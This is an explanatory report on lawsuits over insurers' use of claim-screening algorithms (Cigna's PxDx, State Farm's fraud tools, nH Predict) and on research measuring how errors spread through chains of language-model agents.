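Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. By the time a judge ruled on their complaint, there were six plaintiffs, who hoped to represent a larger class of patients. They claimed that Cigna owed them benefits, had breached its duties under the federal law on employee benefit plans, and had violated California's law against unfair competition. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, allowed parts of the case to continue.

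Three of the plaintiffs, Kisting-Leung, Bredlow and Christina Thornhill, lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake, to challenge the use of PxDx. Cigna submitted Kessel's statement that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that none of the three had such a letter on file. The plaintiffs said Cigna routinely hid its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. The court therefore found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not processed these claims. All three still had standing to seek unpaid benefits, because that claim did not depend on how Cigna reached its decision.

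This part of the ruling shows how hard it is for a patient to prove which step caused a denial. The insurer has the records, and a patient whose letter doesn't mention the tool has little other evidence. But Kessel's statement could help other patients, because if every PxDx denial produces a letter, Cigna should be able to identify everyone who received one.

A letter that does mention the tool can count against someone who sues years later. Randall Rentsch received one in 2016 but says he first learned what PxDx was from ProPublica's article in 2023. The court dismissed his benefits and California claims as filed too late, partly because of that letter. It kept his claim for breach of duty because the time limit for that claim could depend on when he actually knew of the alleged violation.

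The court dismissed the benefits claim for all six plaintiffs because they had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. They could have amended the complaint, but the case went ahead on the existing one.

The court sided with the plaintiffs at this stage on the role of the doctors. The plaintiffs' plans allegedly promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because medical directors used PxDx to make the decisions. The court replied that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary, and the court reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the software. The court held that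 federal law, which often overrides state claims about employer health plans, did not override this claim because the California rule regulates insurance.

All of this assumed that the plaintiffs' account was true. The court has not found that Cigna's doctors failed to review claims, or that PxDx denied anyone a payment they were owed.

### The Cigna lawsuits in late 2026

Georgetown Law, which tracks health care lawsuits, lists an order of dismissal in the case on August 13, 2026, but the case continued with two plaintiffs. In the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed the day before the order, both sides agreed to drop Abbas and his individual claims without giving a reason. They stated that this did not affect the remaining plaintiffs, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, or the proposed class. The three people without PxDx letters were no longer plaintiffs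 by then. Dababneh is the only named plaintiff who still has a California claim, because the court had already dismissed Rentsch's.

In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, the parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by October 29 to let them represent the class, and that written arguments on that request finish in March 2027. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and one of its main witnesses was due to testify in mid-October. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027.

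A second proposed class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is pending in federal court in Connecticut. The parties in the two cases are using the same document searches and have agreed to question each Cigna witness only once. Any evidence on how many claims PxDx approved, or how often a full review would have reversed its denials, could therefore be useful in both cases.

### State Farm and the slower route to payment

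*Huskey v. State Farm* is a suit over fraud screening at one of the largest US home insurers. Nobody disputes that Cigna's PxDx exists, but more than a year after this suit began, it was still uncertain whether State Farm's software existed.

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, filed the case in December 2022, and Riian Wynn, another Black homeowner in the state, joined it in March 2023. They allege that since at least 2018 State Farm has used automated tools to predict fraud when a claim arrives and decide whether to pay quickly or look more closely, and that these tools put more Black homeowners on the slower route. According to the plaintiffs, employees who see that a claim was flagged then treat the customer with more suspicion and ask for more documents, so one wrong flag affects every later contact.

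A flagged claim that is eventually paid doesn't appear in a count of denials, but the delay can lead to more damage when the claim is for a roof. Huskey waited almost four months after a hailstorm in June 2021, and she says water leaked into her kitchen and bathrooms while she waited. State Farm paid only for damage inside the house. Wynn's roof membrane blew off in March 2022, along with those of three neighboring townhomes. She says her claim took about three months longer than that of a white neighbor with State Farm insurance and similar damage, and that she received less coverage.

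The plaintiffs do not need to show that anyone at State Farm meant to discriminate. Under the Fair Housing Act, a policy can be illegal because of its disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages one racial group without sufficient justification. Software can have this effect without using race as an input, because addresses, jobs and purchases are correlated with race. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* (2025) reports that researchers found an algorithm at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, had made Black taxpayers three to five times as likely to face an audit in some circumstances. In 2023, the agency confirmed that there was a disparity. This shows that an algorithm can produce racial disparities, but not that State Farm's tools do so.

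Such a bias could also reinforce itself, as the plaintiffs allege. Suppose two groups each file 1,000 claims, and 20 claims in each group are fraudulent. An insurer investigates 100 randomly chosen claims from the first group and 200 from the second. On average it will find two frauds in the first group and four in the second. If it then trains a model on these results and treats every other claim as honest, the second group will look twice as fraudulent, and the model will send even more of that group's claims to investigators. The insurer could avoid this mistake by counting frauds per investigation, which would give 2% for both groups.

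### The survey and State Farm's reply

The main statistical evidence is a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm home insurance customers in the Midwest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) gives the results:

| Customer's experience | White | Black | Stated probability of a chance result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm processed the claim within a month | 39% | 30% | under 5% |
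| State Farm asked for additional material | 46% | 64% | under 1% |
| Three or more interactions with employees | 49% | 58% | under 10% |

The difference in paperwork is the strongest evidence of the three. The last result is weaker, because researchers usually require a probability under 5%. None of them establishes a cause. If more of the Black customers lived where a big storm had created a backlog, that could explain why their claims took longer. Biased adjusters could also produce these differences without any software, and in that case replacing the fraud model would not help. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare claims with similar damage and check which ones the software had flagged. State Farm has the data on its own claims, and the plaintiffs say it could test for bias at low cost.

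State Farm denies the allegations. A spokesman told Bloomberg Law that the company is dedicated to "paying what we owe, promptly and courteously". In court, it criticized the survey's answer categories and said the analysis might not have accounted for factors other than race. It also argued that the Fair Housing Act does not cover claims handling and that the suit would interfere with Illinois's insurance regulation.

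In September 2023 the court dismissed two of the three Fair Housing Act claims but allowed the one about discrimination in services connected with housing. The plaintiffs had to allege a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal link between them. For the link, the court relied on the plaintiffs' description of how machine-learning tools, especially those for detecting fraud, are prone to bias. That made the claim plausible, which is all the law requires at this stage, but at trial the plaintiffs would need evidence about State Farm's own tools.

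They have had difficulty getting it. In February 2024 a magistrate judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, the judge told the parties to identify any screening tools before examining how they worked, and postponed the exchange of claims data for the proposed class.

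The plaintiffs also sent subpoenas to seven outside companies, including Salesforce and Verisk, one of the two data companies in the GM case. State Farm asked for a protective order, and the court put the subpoenas on hold while it considered this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025) records that the court granted the order in January 2025, though the plaintiffs may raise the matter again, and largely refused to make State Farm hand over more information.

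The parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, according to the Clearinghouse. No court had certified a class or ruled on whether State Farm's software treats Black homeowners differently.

In a separate case, the property company Connectors Realty accuses State Farm of presuming that claims from mostly Black zip codes in Illinois are fraudulent. A judge refused in August 2024 to rule for State Farm without a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Bid to End Insured's Discrimination Claims* (2024). An employee or a fixed rule could apply such a presumption using only the address on the claim, without machine learning.

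## Forecasts of nursing-home stays: the nH Predict cases

nH Predict is a program that forecasts how long people will need care after leaving the hospital. Insurers use it while the patient is still in a nursing home, whereas Cigna uses its list after a patient has had a test. Patients in two lawsuits say their insurers treated nH Predict's forecasts as the date to stop paying.

These cases concern post-acute care, which often follows an illness or injury such as a stroke or a broken hip. Medicare pays for it in a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can't practically get it anywhere else. A patient who could manage at home with visits from a therapist no longer qualifies, even if she is far from well. Someone therefore has to judge whether she still needs to be there several times during a long stay.

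UnitedHealth and Humana, the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, used naviHealth, the company that built nH Predict, for this work. naviHealth began managing post-acute care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* is pending in Minnesota and *Barrows v. Humana* in Kentucky. Neither court has decided whether the patients' account is true.

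### How the forecast works

nH Predict compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar past patients, according to the complaint against Humana as described in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, puts the database at about six million patients.

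UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists nH Predict's estimates, which include the length of the stay, the expected improvement, the amount of therapy, the help the patient will need afterwards and the risk of a return to the hospital. Both sides therefore agree that the program forecasts how long a patient will stay, but they disagree about what the insurers did with the forecast.

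A wrong input could make the forecast wrong from the start. Suppose Ruth Keller's mother breaks her hip, and a hospital clerk records that she lives with her daughter when she lives alone. Patients with help at home usually leave sooner, so the program forecasts 14 days instead of 20. Everyone who uses the forecast later sees what seems to be an estimate of her recovery time, but it is too short because of an error about her household.

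### An average used as a limit

Even with correct inputs, a forecast can be right for a group and wrong for many of its members. Suppose 100 patients have the same inputs, so the program forecasts a 20-day stay for each. The table uses invented figures.

| Number of patients | Days each one needs | Total days needed | Days paid if coverage ends on day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 600 | 600 |
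| 30 | 20 | 600 | 600 |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 400 |
| **100** | **average 20** | **2,000** | **1,600** |

The forecast matches the group's average exactly. It does no harm when used for planning, but using it as a limit takes away half the care that the 20 slowest patients need. The limit doesn't lengthen the shorter stays, so the average stay falls to 16 days, and the entire saving comes from those 20 patients.

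The shortened stays could also distort later forecasts. If the program learned from them as though every patient had recovered, it would forecast 16 days for the next 100 patients. Limiting stays to 16 days would reduce the average to 14, and limiting them to 14 would reduce it to 13. The forecasts would keep falling towards 12 days, the time the fastest half of patients need. Anyone comparing the forecasts with actual stays would think them a little generous, because the average stay would always be shorter than the forecast. Neither lawsuit has established whether naviHealth trains the program on stays that its own forecasts helped to shorten.

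A forecast with a range would be harder to misuse. In the example, a patient who still needs care on day 21 must belong to the slow group and will need another 19 days after that. The original average of 20 days no longer applies to her, but a reviewer who sees only that number may think she has stayed too long.

JoAnne Barrows's case may be an example of this. Her doctor told her to keep off her feet for at least six weeks, according to Law Commentary's *Class Action Lawsuit Accuses Humana of Using Faulty Algorithm to Deny Claims*, and Humana stopped paying after two. Two weeks makes little sense for someone whose doctor has forbidden her to stand for another month, even if it might be a reasonable average for people of her age with her injury. She says Humana considered her ready to go home while she was bedridden and using a catheter.

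### The alleged path from forecast to discharge

The patients say pressure on staff turned the forecasts into limits. Potter, citing the health news site STAT, writes that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast number of days, and that employees who missed this target risked discipline. The Humana plaintiffs similarly allege that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecast.

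The effect of such a target depends on how managers apply it. On a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours, so applying the target to each patient would leave almost no room for judgment. If managers applied it to the total for all 100 patients in the example, nobody would lose any care, because the early departures offset the late ones. But this is true only if the forecasts are right on average. If the program forecast 18 days for each patient, the target would allow 1,818 days in total. The patients need 2,000, so staff would have to cut 182 days of necessary care to meet the target.

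When coverage is about to end, the nursing home gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, a form whose content federal regulators control. The patient gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals. The Humana plaintiffs say employees also refused to show patients their nH Predict reports. If that is right, Keller's mother would have no way to learn that the forecast assumed she lived with her daughter.

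She would then have to leave, or stay and risk paying the bills herself. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that his records show the fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July 2022, and that it did not cover the services he received after the denial. It denies the allegations about how it made the decision.

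Winning an appeal did not always prevent another denial. The Humana plaintiffs say Sharon Merkley kept winning her appeals, yet Humana refused the same care seven times in 30 days and five more times after another hospital stay. They allege that Humana and naviHealth asked for updated medical records after a reversal, issued a new denial and made the patient appeal again.

A new review can be legitimate, because a patient who needed care on Monday may not need it two weeks later. But repeated denials create a chain of appeals, and the patient must win every one. If each appeal had a 90% chance of success and the results were independent, a patient would have a 48% chance of winning seven in a row.

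### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a planning tool. Knowing roughly when a patient will leave gives staff time to arrange home care, order safety equipment or find her another home. This is a sensible use of an average, because arranging a ramp a week early does little harm.

In the company's account, care coordinators follow each patient's progress. They are licensed professionals, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve further care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a stay still qualifies, a medical director reviews the patient's records against Medicare's criteria and decides. UnitedHealth Group says the medical directors are all licensed physicians, receive eight to twelve weeks of training, and deny coverage "without relying on nH Predict". naviHealth has about 122 medical directors, some 1,500 coordinators for patients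 already in care, and 460 for prior authorization.

If this account is accurate, the doctors do far more than the medical directors at Cigna allegedly did. The staff numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether they do. Cigna's internal records gave both the number of denials and the average time spent on each, but no such figures have emerged for naviHealth. UnitedHealth has agreed to tell the plaintiffs how many notices of non-coverage went out, which would help them estimate the doctors' workload.

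The company also says coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care, but that the coordinators make the final choice of dates. A forecast could therefore affect coverage even if no doctor looked at it. Suppose a patient needs 40 days of care, and each review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly ending her coverage. If weekly reviews start on day 20, she has three reviews before day 40 and a 14.3% chance of losing coverage too soon. If a short forecast moves the first review to day 13, she has four reviews and an 18.5% chance.

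The forecast could also reach the medical director indirectly. UnitedHealth says nH Predict gives information to nursing homes and families as well as to coordinators. If a nursing home plans a discharge for day 14 because of the forecast, its notes may describe a patient preparing to go home. A medical director who reads those notes is then using evidence influenced by the forecast, even without relying on nH Predict itself. The lawsuits have not shown that this happened.

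### The Senate investigation

The best-known figures on denials come from *Refusal of Recovery*, which the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in October 2024. The staff examined how UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, handled requests for post-acute care from 2019 to 2022. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for such care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

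In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each denied requests for post-acute care at about three times their overall denial rate. Humana denied them at more than sixteen times its own overall rate.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites the investigation as showing that UnitedHealth's denial rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing gives the plaintiffs good reason to ask for records, but it doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's employees and procedures at the same time, and those changes might have increased denials even without the forecasts. The year 2020 is also a poor baseline because insurers suspended some prior authorization during the pandemic to help hospitals free up beds.

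A change in the mix of requests could also raise the denial rate. Suppose an insurer denies 5% of routine requests and 30% of doubtful ones. If doubtful requests grow from 20% to 60% of the total, its overall denial rate doubles from 10% to 20%, even though it treats each kind of request as before.

The Senate's figures cover prior authorization, which mostly determines whether a patient can enter a facility, while the patients in the lawsuits mainly object to insurers ending their stays. UnitedHealth says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization, and that coordinators have not used it for any part of those reviews since May 2023. That statement leaves open whether coordinators used it earlier, during the years the Senate staff studied.

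Comparing types of facility would be a better test. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide more intensive therapy, or for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs. If denials rose just as fast at those facilities, something other than the program was probably responsible. The denial rate rose especially steeply for skilled nursing facilities, which fits the plaintiffs' theory, but a rate that starts low can multiply quickly for many reasons. A convincing comparison would also need to account for differences between patients and for other changes that affected only one type of facility.

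### What survived in the Lokken case

Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on matters that Medicare's standards cover. Those claims would have required him to decide what care the plaintiffs were entitled to, which federal law already governs.

Tunheim allowed two claims to continue, breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. To rule on these claims, the court only has to determine whether the company kept that promise. In June 2025 he confirmed that the claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

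This makes the case narrower than many descriptions suggest. UnitedHealth could lose for breaking its promise about who decides, even if every denial was medically correct. It could also win despite many wrong denials if its doctors really made them. A verdict for either side might therefore be weak evidence of how often nH Predict's forecasts were wrong.

The plaintiffs measure damages by the same reasoning. They say in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because UnitedHealth replaced the promised review with nH Predict. They can calculate an overpayment without proving that any particular patient needed another week of care. But the filed rate doctrine can bar claims about premiums, and it blocked some of the claims against Allstate. UnitedHealth asked in August 2026 to add that defense. The plaintiffs objected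 that the request came far too late, and cited an earlier case in which the doctrine did not bar claims about a practice that a company had not disclosed to regulators.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the amendment on September 1, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026). UnitedHealth may now raise the defense, but the court has not decided whether it applies.

### The March 2026 discovery order

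UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025, so the plaintiffs could seek evidence about the whole proposed class from the start. On March 9, 2026, she ruled on what UnitedHealth had to hand over.

| Subject | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
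| nH Predict | Records of its design, development goals, expected benefits and use, and the names of its developers | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Claims handling | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | Policies for the two types of facility where UnitedHealth does not use the program |
| Finances | Records of the naviHealth purchase that concern post-acute claims or projected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
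| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, its members' names, and records of government investigations into AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota considered records about care coordinators directly relevant, although UnitedHealth had argued that coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. The court's view of this chain of decisions is more realistic, because a coordinator chooses whether to extend a stay or refer it to a doctor, and pressure on coordinators could therefore increase the number of patients at risk of a denial. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce documents showing that medical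 directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied, but those documents would not show whether targets put pressure on coordinators.

Without the program's data and code, the plaintiffs will find it hard to test how nH Predict produces its forecasts or to reproduce a patient's result. The court's refusal to order production of policies for the other facilities also makes it harder to compare facility types. But the plaintiffs could still learn a lot from how people used the forecasts. UnitedHealth must identify the medical directors and coordinators involved in decisions to issue notices to 300 members of the proposed class. The company had also offered records for a random sample of class members.

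With such records, the plaintiffs could compare each forecast discharge date with the date coverage ended. Many matches would look suspicious but wouldn't be conclusive, because UnitedHealth says the forecasts helped to set review dates. The outcomes of those reviews would be more useful evidence. UnitedHealth's account would be more convincing if medical directors regularly extended stays past the forecast date for patients who still needed care, but if they almost never did, the forecast would look much more like a limit. The sample would have to include patients whose coverage continued, not only those who were denied.

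The order gave UnitedHealth 21 days. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the company could not meet the deadline because there was so much data and records going back nearly nine years were difficult to collect. *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) then allowed another short delay in May.

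### Why the Humana patients could sue before finishing their appeals

*Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in the Humana case alleges that the company used nH Predict "in place of real doctors". Humana denies this in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), saying that it never used the program to make adverse coverage decisions and that physicians decided each case individually under Medicare's criteria.

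Humana first tried to end the case on procedural grounds. Anyone with a claim that arises under the Medicare Act must normally complete a series of administrative appeals before going to court, a requirement called exhaustion. The patients admitted they had not done so. Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings ruled on August 14, 2025, for two reasons, that they could sue anyway.

First, most of the plaintiffs' claims were about the process that Humana had promised and the premiums they had paid for it. The plaintiffs could prove those claims without showing that Humana should have paid for more care, so the claims did not arise under the Medicare Act and did not require appeals.

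The second reason covered any claims that did depend on coverage decisions. Jennings excused the patients from finishing their appeals because, on the facts they alleged, waiting would cause irreparable harm and the appeals would be futile. Paying the bill later could not undo a medical setback in a patient who had gone without care. Merkley's repeated denials suggested that a successful appeal might bring no lasting relief. The plaintiffs also say that when a case reached an administrative law judge, Humana usually paid the claim, which ended the case before it could reach the Medicare Appeals Council or a court.

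If that allegation is true, a systematic error could stay hidden, because each payment would correct one patient's result while preventing anyone from examining the process that produced it. Humana could reply that payment is an ordinary way to settle a disputed claim. The court has not decided which explanation is right.

Jennings then considered which claims the Medicare Act overrides. She let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, as Tunheim had in the UnitedHealth case. She also allowed claims for fraud and for unjust enrichment, which means keeping money that in fairness belongs to someone else. Tunheim had dismissed unjust enrichment because the UnitedHealth plaintiffs based it on unpaid medical benefits, but the Humana plaintiffs based theirs on premiums for a service they say they never received. Jennings wrote in one sentence that the Medicare Act overrides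 this claim, but her reasoning and final order both allow it to continue.

She dismissed the other four claims, including one under North Carolina's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs had already conceded three of them.

### Class certification

No court had certified a class in the UnitedHealth case by September 4, 2026, when the company filed its latest answer. Certification would let the named plaintiffs represent everyone in a similar position, and it depends largely on whether the court can answer the main questions for the whole group at once. The plaintiffs can point to a common program and a common promise about who would make decisions. UnitedHealth and Humana say doctors judged each patient separately, and Humana adds that the proposed nationwide class probably includes millions of people.

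The dispute over the facts therefore also affects class certification. Evidence that staff everywhere had to follow the forecast would help the plaintiffs on both, but if doctors often departed from it, the court might have to examine patients one by one.

Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, set a December 31, 2026, deadline for the certification motion against UnitedHealth and said the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on September 1 she gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for other steps. Georgetown Law also lists another scheduling order on September 18.

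The *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the Humana plaintiffs until October 15, 2026, to file their motion. Humana's response is due on January 13, 2027, and the plaintiffs' reply on April 13, so a decision before spring is unlikely. According to the *Joint Status Report* (2026), Humana plans to question the named plaintiffs and some of their relatives under oath, and may also question former naviHealth employees. Those employees could be especially useful witnesses on whether a coordinator was free to ignore a forecast.

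Many of the patients have died, and the cases are still unresolved. In July 2026 the Minnesota plaintiffs filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to replace William Hull with the executors of his estate. Five of the eight named plaintiffs in that case are now estates, and Barrows's estate has taken her place in the case against Humana.

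## What experiments show about chains of language-model agents

The programs in the lawsuits over Cigna, State Farm and nH Predict produce a match, a flag or a number. Language-model agents mostly pass each other text, and each agent can correct, drop or build on what it receives. Whether an error survives therefore depends partly on what later agents do with it, and researchers have begun to measure this.

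### Four agents on one claim

Suppose Ruth Keller's policy does cover hail, and her insurer handles the claim with four agents. The document reader takes facts from her report, her photographs and a roofer's estimate. The policy checker compares those facts with her coverage, the assessor calculates the payment, and the letter writer explains it to her.

The roofer's estimate is $18,400, but the document reader records $14,800. The policy checker confirms that the policyholder has hail coverage. The assessor subtracts her $2,000 deductible, the part of a loss that she pays herself, and gets $12,800 instead of $16,400. The letter gives $12,800 as the cost of the repair minus the deductible. The arithmetic in the letter is correct, so someone who reads only the letter will find nothing wrong.

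Chains like this are still uncommon in insurance. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best described most agentic AI in the industry as early pilots. Roy and Singh (2026) write in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* that underwriting decisions in business insurance are still rarely fully automated.

According to the German insurer Allianz, its Project Nemo in Australia uses seven agents to process claims of under A$500 for food that spoiled after severe weather. Separate agents check coverage, weather and signs of fraud, and an employee makes the final decision on payment. The low limit keeps the cost of any single mistake small, and weather data provides an independent check on the customer's account.

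*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that helps billing staff predict whether an insurer will deny a medical claim. A coordinator sends questions to four specialist agents, and another agent checks the report for private information. All of them run on the same language model. On synthetic claims, 214 of the system's 216 citations of policy documents passed a validity check, but a report can cite a real policy passage and still apply it to the wrong facts.

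### How a wrong figure becomes a conclusion

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a chain much like Keller's. Its four agents produced financial reports: a researcher took figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer could not consult the filings.

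After the researcher's step, Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures across 140 questions. They moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 points. They call these errors hallucinations, the usual term for false or unsupported statements from a language model.

In their model, an error goes through four states. It begins as a raw fact that anyone with the source can look up. It then becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes "invisible" in a report that the reviewer has approved. In Keller's claim, the four states would be the $14,800 estimate, the $12,800 payment, the sentence explaining the payment and the approved letter.

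Two checks for the planted errors ran after each step. In one, the language model GPT-4o judged whether a figure seemed suspicious, without access to the filings. In the other, a simple program compared figures with the correct ones.

| Text checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the comparison program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
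| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In the final version, both methods missed the same 82 of the 346 errors. Most of the decline came before the reviewer's step. Once the analyst has turned two figures into an 8.3% increase, a checker has to find both figures and repeat the calculation to see that the percentage is wrong.

### Where to put the checks

In another experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any check, 60.7% of the planted errors survived in the final report. The figure was 58.4% with a check only at the end and 16.2% with a check after each handoff.

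They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim, because the checks at the handoffs also sent corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only detect errors and so would leave about as many as no check at all. A fairer comparison would have let the final check send the report back for correction.

The escape rates in the paper have a similar problem. The checks after the first, second and third agents missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the planted errors. Singh and Pawar treat these as the chances that an error gets past each handoff, and multiply them to predict how many will survive:

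0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The multiplication assumes that the checks miss errors independently, but they often missed the same errors. Together, the three checks missed 23.1% of the errors, barely fewer than the first check alone. Some of the missed errors dropped out of the text anyway, so the final figure was 16.2%.

The 89.3% figure also understates how well late checks work. Only 24.6% of the planted errors were still in the text when the writer finished, because earlier checks had removed many of them. The third check caught 10.7% of the original 346, which would be about 43% of those that remained. In the experiment without corrections, the comparison program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final version.

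It is still best to start with an early check. The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the errors, and the other two checks added only 1.5 percentage points. Keller's insurer would do best to compare the document reader's figures with the roofer's estimate before the policy checker uses them.

In 87 of the 266 cases where the checks caught an error, the next agent left out the wrong figure without putting in the right one. This would be a nuisance in Keller's letter, but a missing amount is easier to notice than a wrong one.

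These checks used the correct values for comparison. An insurer has something similar only when the original document is right, as the roofer's estimate is here.

### When later agents correct errors, and when they make them worse

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that later agents often improve the responses they receive. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. They scored each response from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more false or unsupported content. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

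They also traced individual statements from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the statement | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected an error | 35.2% |
| The next agent weakened an error | 19.4% |
| The next agent kept an error | 21.3% |
| The next agent made an error worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent deleted the statement | 11.4% |
| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct statement | 3.8% |
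| The next agent changed the meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

Agents made errors worse more often at the first handoff (8.9%) than at the second (5.6%). Scores were also worse when a response had drifted from the original question, and on topics such as black holes, where the models' statements were already less accurate.

Part of the improvement may be due to the choice of models. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, which indicates that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third in these 500 runs. Llama might simply make fewer unsupported statements. A separate test that varied the order suggests that position matters too. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 on average when it went first, but chains that ended with it scored 0.326 and 0.338. Chains that ended with Llama scored lower still, at 0.263 and 0.271.

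Despite this improvement, factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, as the agents removed correct details along with false ones. A single model that could look up documents was more accurate than the chains, though it made more unsupported statements. In a claim, a deletion can be as harmful as a false statement. If an agent shortens Keller's report and leaves out the water in her kitchen, the payment may be too low even if every sentence in the letter is true.

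Two differences probably explain why agents corrected so much here and so little in Singh and Pawar's chain. Every agent in *Hallucination Cascade* received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The models had also encountered the topics in training, so a later agent could correct a false statement about photosynthesis without looking anything up. A model can't learn what Keller's roofer charged from general training, so later agents in an insurance chain can correct an error in that figure only if they can see the estimate.

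### Errors that reach every agent

Agents can also adopt an error without examining it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) imitated an accidental mistake by adding an outdated notice about a change of data source to the first agent's instructions. They tested six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents, with three or four agents in each team. An agent counted as affected if it repeated or relied on the notice, but not if it rejected it.

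The error reached every agent in five of the frameworks and an average of 89.2% of agents in the sixth, LangChain. Several teams included a reviewer or quality checker, but these agents did not reliably stop the spread.

This was a severe test, because language models generally give their instructions more weight than other text. An error that an agent picks up from a customer's document might spread less easily. The experiment also counted the agents that adopted the error, not the resulting wrong decisions, so a 100% spread among agents doesn't mean that 100% of claims would go wrong. It is still good evidence that a reviewer role alone offers little protection.

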